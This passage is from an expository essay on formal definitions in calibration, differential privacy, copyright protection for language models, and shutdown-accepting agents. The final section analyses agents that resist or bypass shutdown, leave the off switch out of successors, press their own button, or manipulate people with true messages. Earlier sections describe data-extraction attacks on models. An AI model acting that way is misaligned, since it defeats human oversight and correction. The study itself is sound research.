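A low average calibration error can also hide large errors at some confidence levels. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average error of 0.12, among the best results, but their worst bins had errors of 0.5 and 0.75, respectively. Gemini's worst bin held at most 16% of its answers, since a larger share would have raised the average above 0.12, but a user who relied on one of those answers would have been badly misled. GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly calibrated at its highest confidence level, where people are most likely to act on an answer. The more accurate models were also not always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the better-calibrated models with an accuracy of only 41%, while Gemini 3, the second-best performer, had a calibration error of 0.27.

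*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found the same split between calibration and accuracy among models trained to judge evidence. The best-calibrated models had half the calibration error of the most accurate one. Calibration carried over to new scientific domains, but the ability to tell which claims would hold up did not. A developer who checked only calibration in a new domain could miss the loss of that more useful ability.

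### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to demand calibration within many overlapping groups at once, which researchers call multicalibration. Loi and Heitz give an example of what overall calibration can miss. Of 100 released prisoners with a score of 0.8, 80 reoffend, so the score is calibrated. But 81 of the 100 are men, of whom 80 reoffend, and none of the other 19 people do. Multicalibration requires, for every group G on a chosen list and every score v,

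Pr[Y = 1 | R = v, person in G] = v

A developer can achieve this by correcting the scores repeatedly. Suppose the good borrowers in district A are the people with clean credit records, and that this group is on the list. They have a score of 0.7 but 90% of them repay, so the developer raises their score to 0.9. The remaining applicants in A still have a score of 0.7 but only 50% repay, so the developer lowers their score to 0.5. These two corrections undo the redlining and reduce the Brier score in A from 0.21 to 0.19 and then to 0.17. Because every correction must reduce the Brier score, the process cannot go on forever.

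The main difficulty with checking calibration group by group is the amount of data required. Estimating a repayment rate to within about 5 points takes roughly 400 people, so checking a group that makes up 1% of applicants at each of ten score levels takes about 400,000 applicants, assuming the group is spread evenly over the levels. Searching a large family of groups for violations can also be as hard as training a good predictor. The result also depends on which groups are listed. If the list contains only races and districts, the redlining scores pass unchanged, because people of both races in a district repay at the same rate. A lender that never collects credit records cannot list groups defined by them.

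An ignorant forecaster can also pass some stricter tests. One type checks calibration separately on selected days, such as those that follow rain. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) lists this among several variants that known forecasting methods can pass.

Calibration tailored to a decision takes fewer checks than full calibration, which needs one for every score level. A lender with a cutoff of 0.8 needs only two checks. The average score of approved applicants must match the share who repay, and likewise for refused applicants. The lender can then predict the results of its own policy even if some scores are wrong. The guarantee lapses if the lender moves the cutoff to 0.6, and it does not carry over to another lender with different costs. It also doesn't prevent redlining, because redlined scores can be fully calibrated, and fully calibrated scores pass every test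 of this kind. The lender in the example would correctly predict a profit of 25 units and have no way of knowing that 50 was possible.

The most useful repair is probably to score forecasts in a way that rewards information as well as calibration. The Brier score does both, since it equals

Σ w(d) × (d − a(d))² + Σ w(d) × a(d) × (1 − a(d))

where w(d) is the share of forecasts equal to d, and a(d) is again how often the event then happens. The first sum is a penalty for miscalibration. The second is small when the forecasts separate cases that nearly always happen from cases that hardly ever do. The two weather forecasters from the beginning both have zero for the first sum, but the one who always says 30% scores 0.21 overall, and the more skilful one 0.09. As *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes, forecasters also get their best expected score only by reporting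 what they actually believe.

A good Brier score can hide a large calibration error, however. Suppose an event happens half the time, and a forecaster says 95% when the true chance is 85%, and 5% when it is 15%. The forecaster's score is about 0.14, far better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But an insurer who set premiums using the 5% forecasts would face three times as many claims as expected. That is a reason to report calibration error next to the Brier score, as the benchmark does. Forecasters don't have to worsen one to improve the other. Hart mentions a method called "calibeating", which takes any forecaster's predictions and guarantees a Brier score that is lower by that forecaster's calibration error. In the study of scientific evidence, training language models on scores of this kind improved both calibration and discrimination.

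No single Brier score can serve as a pass mark, because the score depends on how predictable the events are. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that a constant forecast can do well when outcomes are lopsided. If an event happens 5% of the time, always forecasting 5% scores below 0.05, which looks excellent next to the figures for language models but doesn't distinguish one case from another. A forecast should be compared with the best one that could be made from the available information, but often nobody has made that forecast. The redlining lender's predictions have a Brier score of about 0.17 across the two districts. Predicting each applicant's own probability of repayment would lower it only to about 0.15, and a regulator would have to build the better model to find that out.

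## Definitions of privacy and copying that permit what they were meant to prevent

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change published results. Earlier attempts to protect personal data had failed badly. In one case, a researcher found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a supposedly anonymous dataset. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) argues that the fault in such cases lay in the privacy goals, not in how they were carried out. Differential privacy is a much better goal, but it still permits some disclosures that most people would call a loss of privacy, including one kind that its inventors permitted on purpose.

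### Mary's insurance premiums

Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurer raises her premiums after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study has harmed her, but her premiums would have risen even if she hadn't taken part. Differential privacy limits only the harm that depends on her taking part. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, accept that people know more about a smoker after such a study. They don't count this as a leak, because the conclusion affects the smoker the same way whether or not the smoker's data are in the study.

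The definition does prevent other disclosures. Suppose a medical database answers any question about how many people have some condition. Someone could ask how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people other than Mr X have it. The difference between the two answers reveals whether he has the trait. With enough random noise in each answer, the difference reveals little about him.

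A privacy test could compare what people know about Mary before and after a release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that this test counts everything anyone learns as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer. Differential privacy instead compares the release with one that left out Mary's data. This comparison suits a study of thousands of strangers but works less well when the other people in the data are her relatives.

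### Correlated records

Suppose Bob lives with nine relatives, and a contagious disease has infected either all ten or none, with equal probability. A health agency publishes the number of cases at Bob's address, adding random noise that averages 1 in size, which gives ε = 1. Anyone who guesses that Bob is ill when the published number is above 5, and healthy otherwise, will be right 99.7% of the time. If only Bob's record were in doubt, the best guess would be right about 70% of the time.

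Bob can't prevent this by withholding his record, because the true number would then be 0 or 9, and a guess with the cutoff at 4.5 would still be right 99.4% of the time. So the agency has revealed Bob's diagnosis while keeping its promise that his participation makes little difference.

*Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (Machanavajjhala, 2012) summarises a "no free lunch" theorem, from work with Kifer, that nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without making assumptions about how the data arose and what an attacker already knows. A useful release must let readers tell at least two possible datasets apart. If an attacker already knows that the real dataset is one of those two, and that Bob is ill in one and healthy in the other, the release reveals whether Bob is ill, however the publisher produced it.

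Mittal, Liu and Chakraborty, in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, report an attack of this kind on real data from Gowalla, a social network for sharing locations. They used people's friendships to infer sensitive locations from differentially private answers. They also wrote that differential privacy assumes different people's records are independent. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments that it makes no such assumption. The guarantee holds for any data, but it conceals only the data that come *from* each person, not all the data *about* them.

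McSherry is right about the mathematics, since the definition doesn't require independence. Mittal accepted the distinction between withholding your data and keeping it secret, but argued that in most social, communication and genetic data the first doesn't ensure the second. For example, withholding your genome from a database may not keep it secret if a close relative has contributed theirs. McSherry answered that it's an open ethical question whether you have a right to stop the relative, and that in a real sense your genome is not your secret.

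Some of the leakage that Mittal and colleagues measured may not come from the published answer. When McSherry asked about their figures, Liu explained that an attacker who knows how the records are related has some information even at ε = 0. At ε = 0 the published answer doesn't depend on the data, so the attacker must have got that information elsewhere.

Mittal and colleagues propose adding more noise when records depend on each other. Bob's household would need about ten times as much, because all ten records change together. But the publisher must know how strong the dependence is, and the guarantee can fail if the publisher underestimates it. The remedy therefore needs an assumption about the data, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.

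Defenders of differential privacy reply that learning about populations is the purpose of statistics. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about the 2020 US census. Kenny and colleagues had used census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private data as with the older data, so they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues answered that calling such a prediction a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack". They argued that the prediction is not really about the individual, since it changes if the person moves to another part of the country.

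This is convincing for millions of voters and for Mary, but less so for Bob, whose "population" is the ten people at his address, or for someone whose sister's genome is in a database. In the last two cases, an attacker learns a specific fact about one person from a few identifiable relatives. McSherry more or less conceded this when suggesting a new abstract for Mittal and colleagues' paper, writing that with correlated records, differential privacy does not guarantee that nobody will learn overly specific information about the participants. Dwork had written in 2011 that differential privacy "addresses all concerns one might have about the leakage of her personal information", but that is true only if the concerns are about the effect of contributing one's own record.

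### Protection for groups

Differential privacy does give small groups some protection, and the amount follows directly from the definition. Suppose a secret appears in k records. Let D₀ be the full dataset, D₁ the dataset without the first of these records, and so on up to D_k, from which all k are missing. Each dataset differs from the next by one record, so the guarantee applies at every step (taking δ = 0):

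Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S]

The secret is therefore protected at kε instead of ε. With ε = 1, ten records can make a result about 22,000 times as likely, the same factor as for ten separate releases about one record. Five records allow a factor of 148. If a result has a 1% chance of appearing without them, its chance with them is bounded at 148%, which is no limit.

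The extra allowance δ also grows. Over ten steps at ε = 1, it increases by a factor of about 12,800 (1 + e + e² + … + e⁹), so an allowance of one in a million becomes more than 1%.

These figures are upper limits, and a release may reveal much less. But the example of Bob's household reaches the limit, because a published number of 10 or more is 22,000 times as likely if the family is ill as if it is healthy.

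The agency could protect the whole household at ε = 1 by setting ε = 0.1 for each record, which requires ten times as much noise. An average error of 10 is trivial in a national total, but it makes a count of ten people useless. That is reasonable, since the family wants to hide the household's count. However, the agency has to know in advance how many records might contain the same secret.

### Secrets in text

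Nobody knows that number for written language. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examines what differential privacy guarantees when developers use it to train language models, which can memorise and repeat their training data. The developer must first decide what counts as one record. Researchers have tried single words, sentences, documents and everything one user wrote.

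Privacy guarantees for individual words or sentences are mostly inadequate, because few secrets are contained in a single word or sentence. A password might be, but someone's illness probably comes up in many messages. Brown and colleagues therefore prefer guarantees that cover all of a user's data, but they argue that even these are not enough, because people talk about each other.

In the paper's main example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Bob asks who will get custody of the children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce. If the developer removes everything Alice wrote, both of Bob's messages remain. If the developer removes the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, the message to Charlie remains. Two people have written about the divorce, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for each user permits a factor of e², or about 7. If eight more friends write about it, the factor is again about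 22,000, although Alice may consider her divorce just as private as before.

The person most harmed by a leak may have written none of the data. In a dataset of emails from the energy company Enron, Brown and colleagues found that an employee had sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. She could not have protected the number by withholding her own emails, because the dataset contained none.

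The number of people who share a secret can also be very large. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before publishing. If they all mentioned the leak in their emails, a model trained on those emails would need ε = 1/300 per user to give the secret the protection of ε = 1. Removing duplicate emails would not solve the problem either, because the journalists would have described the same facts in different words.

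Brown and colleagues also object that whether it is acceptable to pass on information depends on who is telling whom, and why. This objection applies even to a secret in a single message. They rely on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which changing the subject, sender, recipient, type of information or terms of sharing can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation. If Bob texts a crisis helpline, the counsellor may tell the emergency services that he is in danger, but may not tell his employer. The counsellor remembers everything Bob wrote and protects his privacy by judging when to disclose it. Differential privacy instead limits what the model can retain from any one record, regardless of who is asking.

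Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people intended for the public. This is hard to do because people sometimes post text publicly for a particular purpose. For example, one person put a name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub as contact details, and researchers later extracted them from a language model. Someone would have to judge the context of each text, which is the difficulty that Brown and colleagues raise against other methods.

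Brown and colleagues also accept that training with differential privacy is better for each user than training without it, and that models usually leak less than the formula permits. The guarantee means roughly what people would expect for a search history, which normally stays with one user, but they seem right that it loses most of its meaning for secrets that circulate among friends or colleagues.

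Dinh and Fioretto (2023), in *Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, tried to take context into account. They trained a detector to flag sentences likely to lead up to a secret, and added noise only when their language model learned from those sentences. The δ in their guarantee therefore cannot be smaller than the share of sensitive sentences the detector misses. Their detector caught more than 98% of reworded versions of a test sentence. If it caught exactly 98% of sensitive sentences, δ would be at least 0.02, about 200 million times the value the US Census Bureau reported for its redistricting data.

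The researchers tested the method by planting a fake three-digit bank code in the training text and ranking all possible codes by how probable the trained model made them. The real code ranked between 80th and 200th, compared with the top 50 after standard differentially private training. This is a good result, but it is weak evidence about shared secrets, because a bank code has a recognisable form, unlike the news of Alice's divorce. In one of the two datasets, the researchers planted the sentence containing the code 450 times. Their formal guarantee covers one sentence at a time, so the group formula multiplies its ε by 450, and they had not proved the protection they observed.

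### Near access-freeness

Developers of language models also want assurance that a model won't reproduce copyrighted works from its training data. In 2023, Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a definition of "provable copyright protection" called near access-freeness. In US law, a copyright holder has to prove that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. The definition therefore compares the real model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. For every copyrighted work c and every prompt x, it implies that

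Pr[model copies c | x] ≤ 2^k · Pr[safe model copies c | x]

where copying means producing something substantially similar. If the safe model would produce something like c once in a billion attempts, then with k = 10 the real model does so at most about once in a million. With k = 30 there is no limit, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

Vyas and colleagues also described how to build such a model. The developer divides the training data into two parts, ideally so that no work appears in both, and trains one model on each. The final model gives every output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two probabilities that these models assign to it. A passage that only one model has memorised should become very unlikely, because the other model would hardly ever produce it.

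Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model built in this way can still reproduce a work word for word. The counterexample uses a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. When a prompt exactly matches a description, the model returns the work. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary language model, which gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.

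Suppose the first part of the data contains a certain poem, the second part does not, and no other work has the same description. When a user enters the description as a prompt, the first model returns the poem with probability 1 and everything else with probability 0. The second model gives the poem a tiny probability, say 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The smaller of the two probabilities is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the poem and 0 for every other text. Scaling these numbers to add up to 1 gives the poem probability 1, so the final model returns it every time.

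The model still satisfies the formula. For this prompt k is 1,000, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1, so the formula permits copying with probability 1. Vyas and colleagues' method gives a small k only for prompts on which the two models mostly agree, but this prompt depends on a work that only one of them was trained on.

Cohen shows that requiring a small k for every prompt also fails, because users can send more than one prompt. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, so its answers contain no information about any work. The real model answers the prompt "1" with the first binary digit of its training data, "2" with the second, and so on. Each answer has probability 1 under the real model and ½ under the safe model, which satisfies the definition with k = 1. A user who sends enough prompts can still read out the entire dataset.

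A smaller k slows this down but doesn't prevent it. With k = 0.1, the model can return the correct digit about 53.6% of the time, so the user asks for each digit several thousand times and takes the more common answer. Differential privacy has the same weakness, since losses add up over many releases, but here an ordinary user can make them add up by asking more questions.

No developer would deliberately build either of these models, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many ordinary settings. Some evidence suggests that more realistic models can fail too. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image generator protected by a variant of Vyas and colleagues' method. They obtained an infringing picture 0.4% of the time when they used a training image's original caption as the prompt, and 13.6% of the time when they made repeated attempts and kept the closest match. Specially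 designed prompts raised these rates to 8.5% and 77.4%. The variant differed enough from the original method that the proved guarantee may not apply to it, but Cohen still regards the results as strong evidence of a weakness.

### Clean-room protection

Cohen calls a training method "tainted" if the same procedure lets a user copy from any dataset the developer chooses, given only the ideas of one work in it. For example, the user could enter a description of those ideas and keep the output. The user can't be to blame, because nobody could know the works in every possible dataset in advance. Near access-freeness allows tainted methods, which any acceptable definition should exclude.

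Cohen's replacement is named after clean-room reverse engineering. A company tells its engineers what a rival's product does but never shows them the product, so any similarity must be a coincidence. Cohen imagines a user whose model was trained on the same data as the real one, minus everything derived from a particular work. The user is β-blameless if they would copy a protected work with probability at most β, whichever work is missing. A training method is "clean" if every β-blameless user copies with probability at most κ when using the real model. The definition covers the user's whole session, including repeated prompts and edits, so neither of the attacks on near access-freeness works against it.

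Differentially private training provides this protection if the dataset is "golden", which means that it contains at most one item derived from any copyrighted work. It could include the *Abbey Road* album cover or a parody of it, but not both. To see why this works, suppose the dataset gives access to N copyrighted works. Removing what derives from one of them changes at most one record. A blameless user's chance of copying that work is therefore at most e^ε · β + δ with the real model. Adding this up over all N works, and including β for works outside the dataset, gives

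κ = (e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ

Cohen gives an example with ε = 5, N = 200,000 and a negligible δ. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, while a famous novelist might accept one in a billion. By the formula, the toast writer needs a β of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the novelist about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen's figures of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵ are too generous.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious person could achieve somewhere between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, so the guarantee might be just enough for the toast but not for the novel. Summing over all N works is probably too pessimistic, since a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. If only 200 of the works were relevant, the toast writer would need a β of only about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

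The golden dataset is a more serious obstacle. If ten items derive from the same song, the group formula raises ε from 5 to 50 for that song, and the permitted factor is about 5 × 10²¹. People quote and parody famous works most, so those works would be the hardest to protect. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a general language model from scratch is hopeless. Developers could instead fine-tune an existing model on a golden dataset, but that would not protect works the model had already memorised, because the imaginary clean room would contain the same model.

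### Legal objections

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, argue that near access-freeness itself gets the law wrong, because someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that this defence would fail. A person who uses a model trained on a work has had access to the work through the model, so any protection has to come from making similar outputs unlikely.

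Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues argue that copyright cannot be "reduced to privacy". They say definitions of this kind are too strict, because they restrict the use of public domain works, unprotected facts and ideas, and fair use. They also say the definitions are too lenient, because protected expression may appear in many items of a dataset. Cohen accepts both points but denies trying to replace copyright law with a formula. The aim is a condition sufficient to prevent copying, which can be too strict but not too lenient. This answers the first complaint well, since a rule that is too strict wastes useful data but doesn't give false assurance. The golden dataset answers the second, but it also makes the guarantee unattainable for the largest models.

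Even a proved guarantee might not help a user in court. US law generally holds people liable for infringement even if they copied unknowingly, and Cohen starts from the view that this can be unjust when a model caused the copying. No one can check that a user was blameless, either. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, except that most of us do it every day. Cohen therefore suggests settling disputes by a rule that doesn't depend on the user's conduct. The model's provider would pay for any infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which expert witnesses could check.

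## Formal models of an AI system that accepts shutdown

Almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown, since the system is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps running. Researchers have built mathematical models of agents that lack this reason, or have a stronger reason to comply, and have proved theorems about them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wrote the requirements that later work usually starts from. They consider an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number attached to each possible outcome. If the agent has a shutdown button, its utility function should meet five requirements:

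- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or provoke people into pressing it.
- It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it does its task.

The button is a simple stand-in for correction of any kind. Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no reason to look for ways to deceive its programmers. They therefore reject using penalties to make it accept correction, for example by subtracting utility whenever it deceives them. An agent that still gains from deception would look for forms of it that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

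### Compensating the agent for shutdown

If an agent gets 10 units of utility for finishing its task and 3 for shutting down, it will give up as many as 7 units to stop someone who is about to press the shutdown button. If it gets 20 for shutting down, it will try to make people press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Designers could make the two outcomes equally valuable at the start, but the utility an agent expects from its task changes as it works.

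Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a correction that adjusts itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, U_N is the utility of the task, U_S is a utility that rewards shutting down, and a is the agent's first action. The agent maximises U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The correction f(a) replaces the utility the agent expects after a press with the utility it would have expected without one. The action then has the same expected utility, E[U_N | no press, a], with or without a press, so the agent won't give up any task utility just to change the chance of a press. After a press, later actions can't change f(a), so the agent does what U_S rewards and shuts down.

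The correction fails completely when the agent builds successors. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery respond to the shutdown button would reduce task utility by 1 unit, while leaving this out would reduce U_S by 1,000 units if someone pressed the button. The agent leaves it out because f(a) would offset the entire loss in U_S. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in task utility and however large the loss in U_S.

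The agent may also press its own button. In their example, the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press, a] rises to 10, and the agent builds the arm. Armstrong's original model avoids this problem because its trigger is a chance event, ideally a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. The probability of a button press isn't fixed when people press the button in response to events.

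Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating expectations might solve the coin problem. They are less hopeful about solving the problem with successors, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong had already warned that an AI system that redesigns itself might not preserve its indifference.

### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Another difficulty is that an agent that learns by trial and error may learn from the interruptions themselves. Suppose an operator stops a robot half the times it enters a corridor. The robot receives a reward of 10 for getting through, 0 if it is stopped, and always 7 for taking another route. Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, estimates the corridor's value from what the robot actually does next, including the stops. Its estimate is therefore about 5, and the robot learns to avoid the operator by taking the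 other route. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, uses the value of the best action available in the corridor, so its estimate is 10 and the robot keeps using the corridor.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) call an agent safely interruptible if, roughly, it does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions. They prove that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa has it after a simple change. Even some idealised agents too powerful for any computer to run can have it.

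In this model, the operator overrides the agent's actions directly, so the agent never decides whether to obey. The theorem therefore assumes obedience and covers only what the agent learns from being overridden, and it doesn't cover the agent's successors.

The result is also hard to extend to other learners. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn about one way of behaving while following another, and Sarsa is "on-policy". *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that this distinction doesn't predict which algorithms ignore interference with their actions. One way of extending Sarsa to this setting makes it behave like Q-learning. Extending the result to groups of agents is harder still. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions that are enough for safe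 interruptibility when agents learn about joint actions, but agents that learn independently must also detect interruptions and discard what they observed during them.

### Uncertainty as a reason to obey

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues published in 2017, gives the agent a positive reason to accept shutdown. An assistant is considering an action worth u to a human, and it wants whatever the human wants but doesn't know u. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let the human decide. A rational human who knows u allows the action only if u is positive, so waiting is worth

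E[max(u, 0)]

which is never less than E[u], the value of acting, or 0. If u is equally likely to be 2 or −3, acting is worth −0.5 and waiting is worth 1. The assistant leaves the switch alone because the human's decision contains information that it needs.

This incentive weakens as the assistant becomes more confident. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. With even odds, waiting still has an expected value of 0.75. But if the assistant is 99% sure that u is 2, the expected value is 1.95 for acting and about 1.78 for waiting, so it disables the switch, which would be reasonable if its confidence were justified.

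### Carey's counterexample

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error makes the assistant confident. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In Carey's example, the assistant can take a safe action or a risky one. The true reward for the risky action is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ, and the assistant tries to infer it from the human's orders. In 10% of cases, the assistant's code has a sign error and calculates the reward as 2 + 52θ.

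| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to the faulty code | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 |

First suppose there is no shutdown button. According to the faulty code, the risky action is better for either value of θ, so the faulty assistant takes it whatever the human recommends. In 10% × 50% = 5% of cases, the code is faulty and θ = 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the expected value by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the expected value is negative under any strategy. The highest expected value the human can achieve is about −1.05, which is worse than not using the assistant.

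Adding a button that works after the assistant has started the risky action but before the reward arrives leaves the expected value negative, because the faulty assistant ignores the button. According to its code, shutdown is never the best choice, so it can explain a shutdown order only as a human mistake, which provides no information about θ. The assistant still tries to use the order to learn what the human wants, as it is meant to in the off-switch game, but the error in its code makes it misread the order.

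Hard-coding the assistant to shut down when told to works better, because the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the assistant starts on the risky one. The payoff is 1 with a correct assistant and 0 with a faulty one, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This protection disappears if the assistant can reach the risky reward by a route that avoids the button. The faulty assistant takes that route, because it believes the human might order a shutdown by mistake, and the loss of 2.5 returns. Carey considers two patches:

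- A large reward for shutting down removes the reason to avoid the button. But correct assistants then shut themselves down too, so the human gains nothing.
- A reward equal to what the assistant expects on reaching the button, which is a simple form of utility indifference, works if the detour costs slightly more than the normal route. If the detour is slightly better, perhaps because the assistant can reuse the button's parts, the assistant takes it.

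Making the assistant exactly indifferent leaves its choice undefined. The human could break ties, but an indifferent assistant would face a tie whenever shutdown was possible, so it would have no independence.

These results are consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume that the assistant updates its beliefs about θ correctly. Carey's assistant can't do this because its reward function is wrong, a case of model misspecification. People want a shutdown button mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong, but the theorems guarantee obedience only when the assistant understands its reward correctly.

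The example shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is likely. With these payoffs, an assistant without a button would be worth using if the sign error occurred in less than about 6% of cases. But developers would have to know the error rate, and a larger possible loss would lower that threshold.

Checking the assistant's model first doesn't always help. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that an assistant follow orders for a trial period and act independently only if it has predicted those orders accurately. Carey imagines an assistant whose software mistakes a good action and a bad one for the same action, and always performs the bad one. The human repeatedly chooses what the assistant sees as one action, so its predictions look perfect. If the good action is shutting down, the assistant will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

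Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module whose code people can verify and which works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to damage or avoid the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

### When the human knows less than the assistant

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the rational human and the shared payoffs. In their main example, the assistant has obtained some code to delete files from the human's computer. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely:

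| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the human should agree only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The four payoffs are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. No other plan does as well, so an assistant whose goals exactly match the human's bypasses the off switch half the time.

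An assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, but a better-informed human can sometimes get less deference. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human can see only the first digit, the assistant always asks and the average payoff is 1. If the human can see the whole number, the best plan is to run one type of code without asking, which raises the average to 4/3. Better communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the assistant send one more kind of message changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

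In these examples, the assistant helps the human by bypassing them. But Carey's faulty assistant also bypasses the human, and someone who sees only that an assistant has disabled its switch can't tell whether it is faulty. A designer who wants the switch to work in every case therefore has to accept a lower payoff in some of them.

### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims to meet all five requirements by ranking obedience above usefulness. The paper's first result is that no single reward function can meet them all in every environment where shutdown earns 0 from then on, some catastrophes earn a positive reward, and the agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward. An agent that maximises a single reward in such an environment will resist shutdown if it expects a positive reward from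 continuing, and it will rewire its reward as soon as it can.

That conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Fixing the value of shutdown at 0 rules out compensation like Armstrong's. The proof also assumes that the agent wants whatever reward it will receive after rewiring, whereas an agent that judged the rewiring by its present goals might refuse it. Nayebi's own agent also maximises a single number, a weighted sum of five objectives:

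1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human's approval, −1 for acting or switching off without it.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: an attainable utility penalty, for changing what the agent could achieve later.
5. Usefulness: the value of the task, between −B and B.

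The weights ensure that the agent can't make up for disobedience by doing better on other goals. If B is 1 and any impact incurs the full penalty of 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet the paper's conditions. By waiting instead of acting, the agent gains 2 × 7 = 14. It can lose at most 2 × 4 in truthfulness, 3 in impact and 2 in usefulness, a total of 13. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy is always to wait for approval, keep the switch working, tell the truth and minimise impact, and then to be as useful as possible.

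This is a real guarantee, but parts of it come from how the game is set up. The game ends when the human says no, so the agent never has to carry out a shutdown. In the multi-round version, any new agent inherits the five objectives by definition, so the successor requirement is assumed rather than proved. An agent that waits for approval before every action also has little of the independence that Carey wanted to preserve.

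Truthfulness doesn't prevent all manipulation. If several true messages have equally low impact, the agent sends the one that makes the human's reply most useful, as measured by its usefulness objective. If that objective contained Carey's sign error, the agent would choose the true message most likely to persuade the human to approve a disaster.

### What the theorem assumes about errors

In practice, developers would have to train a model to estimate the five objectives, and its estimates would contain errors. The abstract says that the guarantee survives if each objective has a small mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error in the combined reward to be small on *every* possible history. A small mean-squared error doesn't ensure this. An error of 10 on one history in a million gives a mean-squared error of only 0.0001, and an agent searching for high rewards might well find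 that history.

For one round, Nayebi proves that

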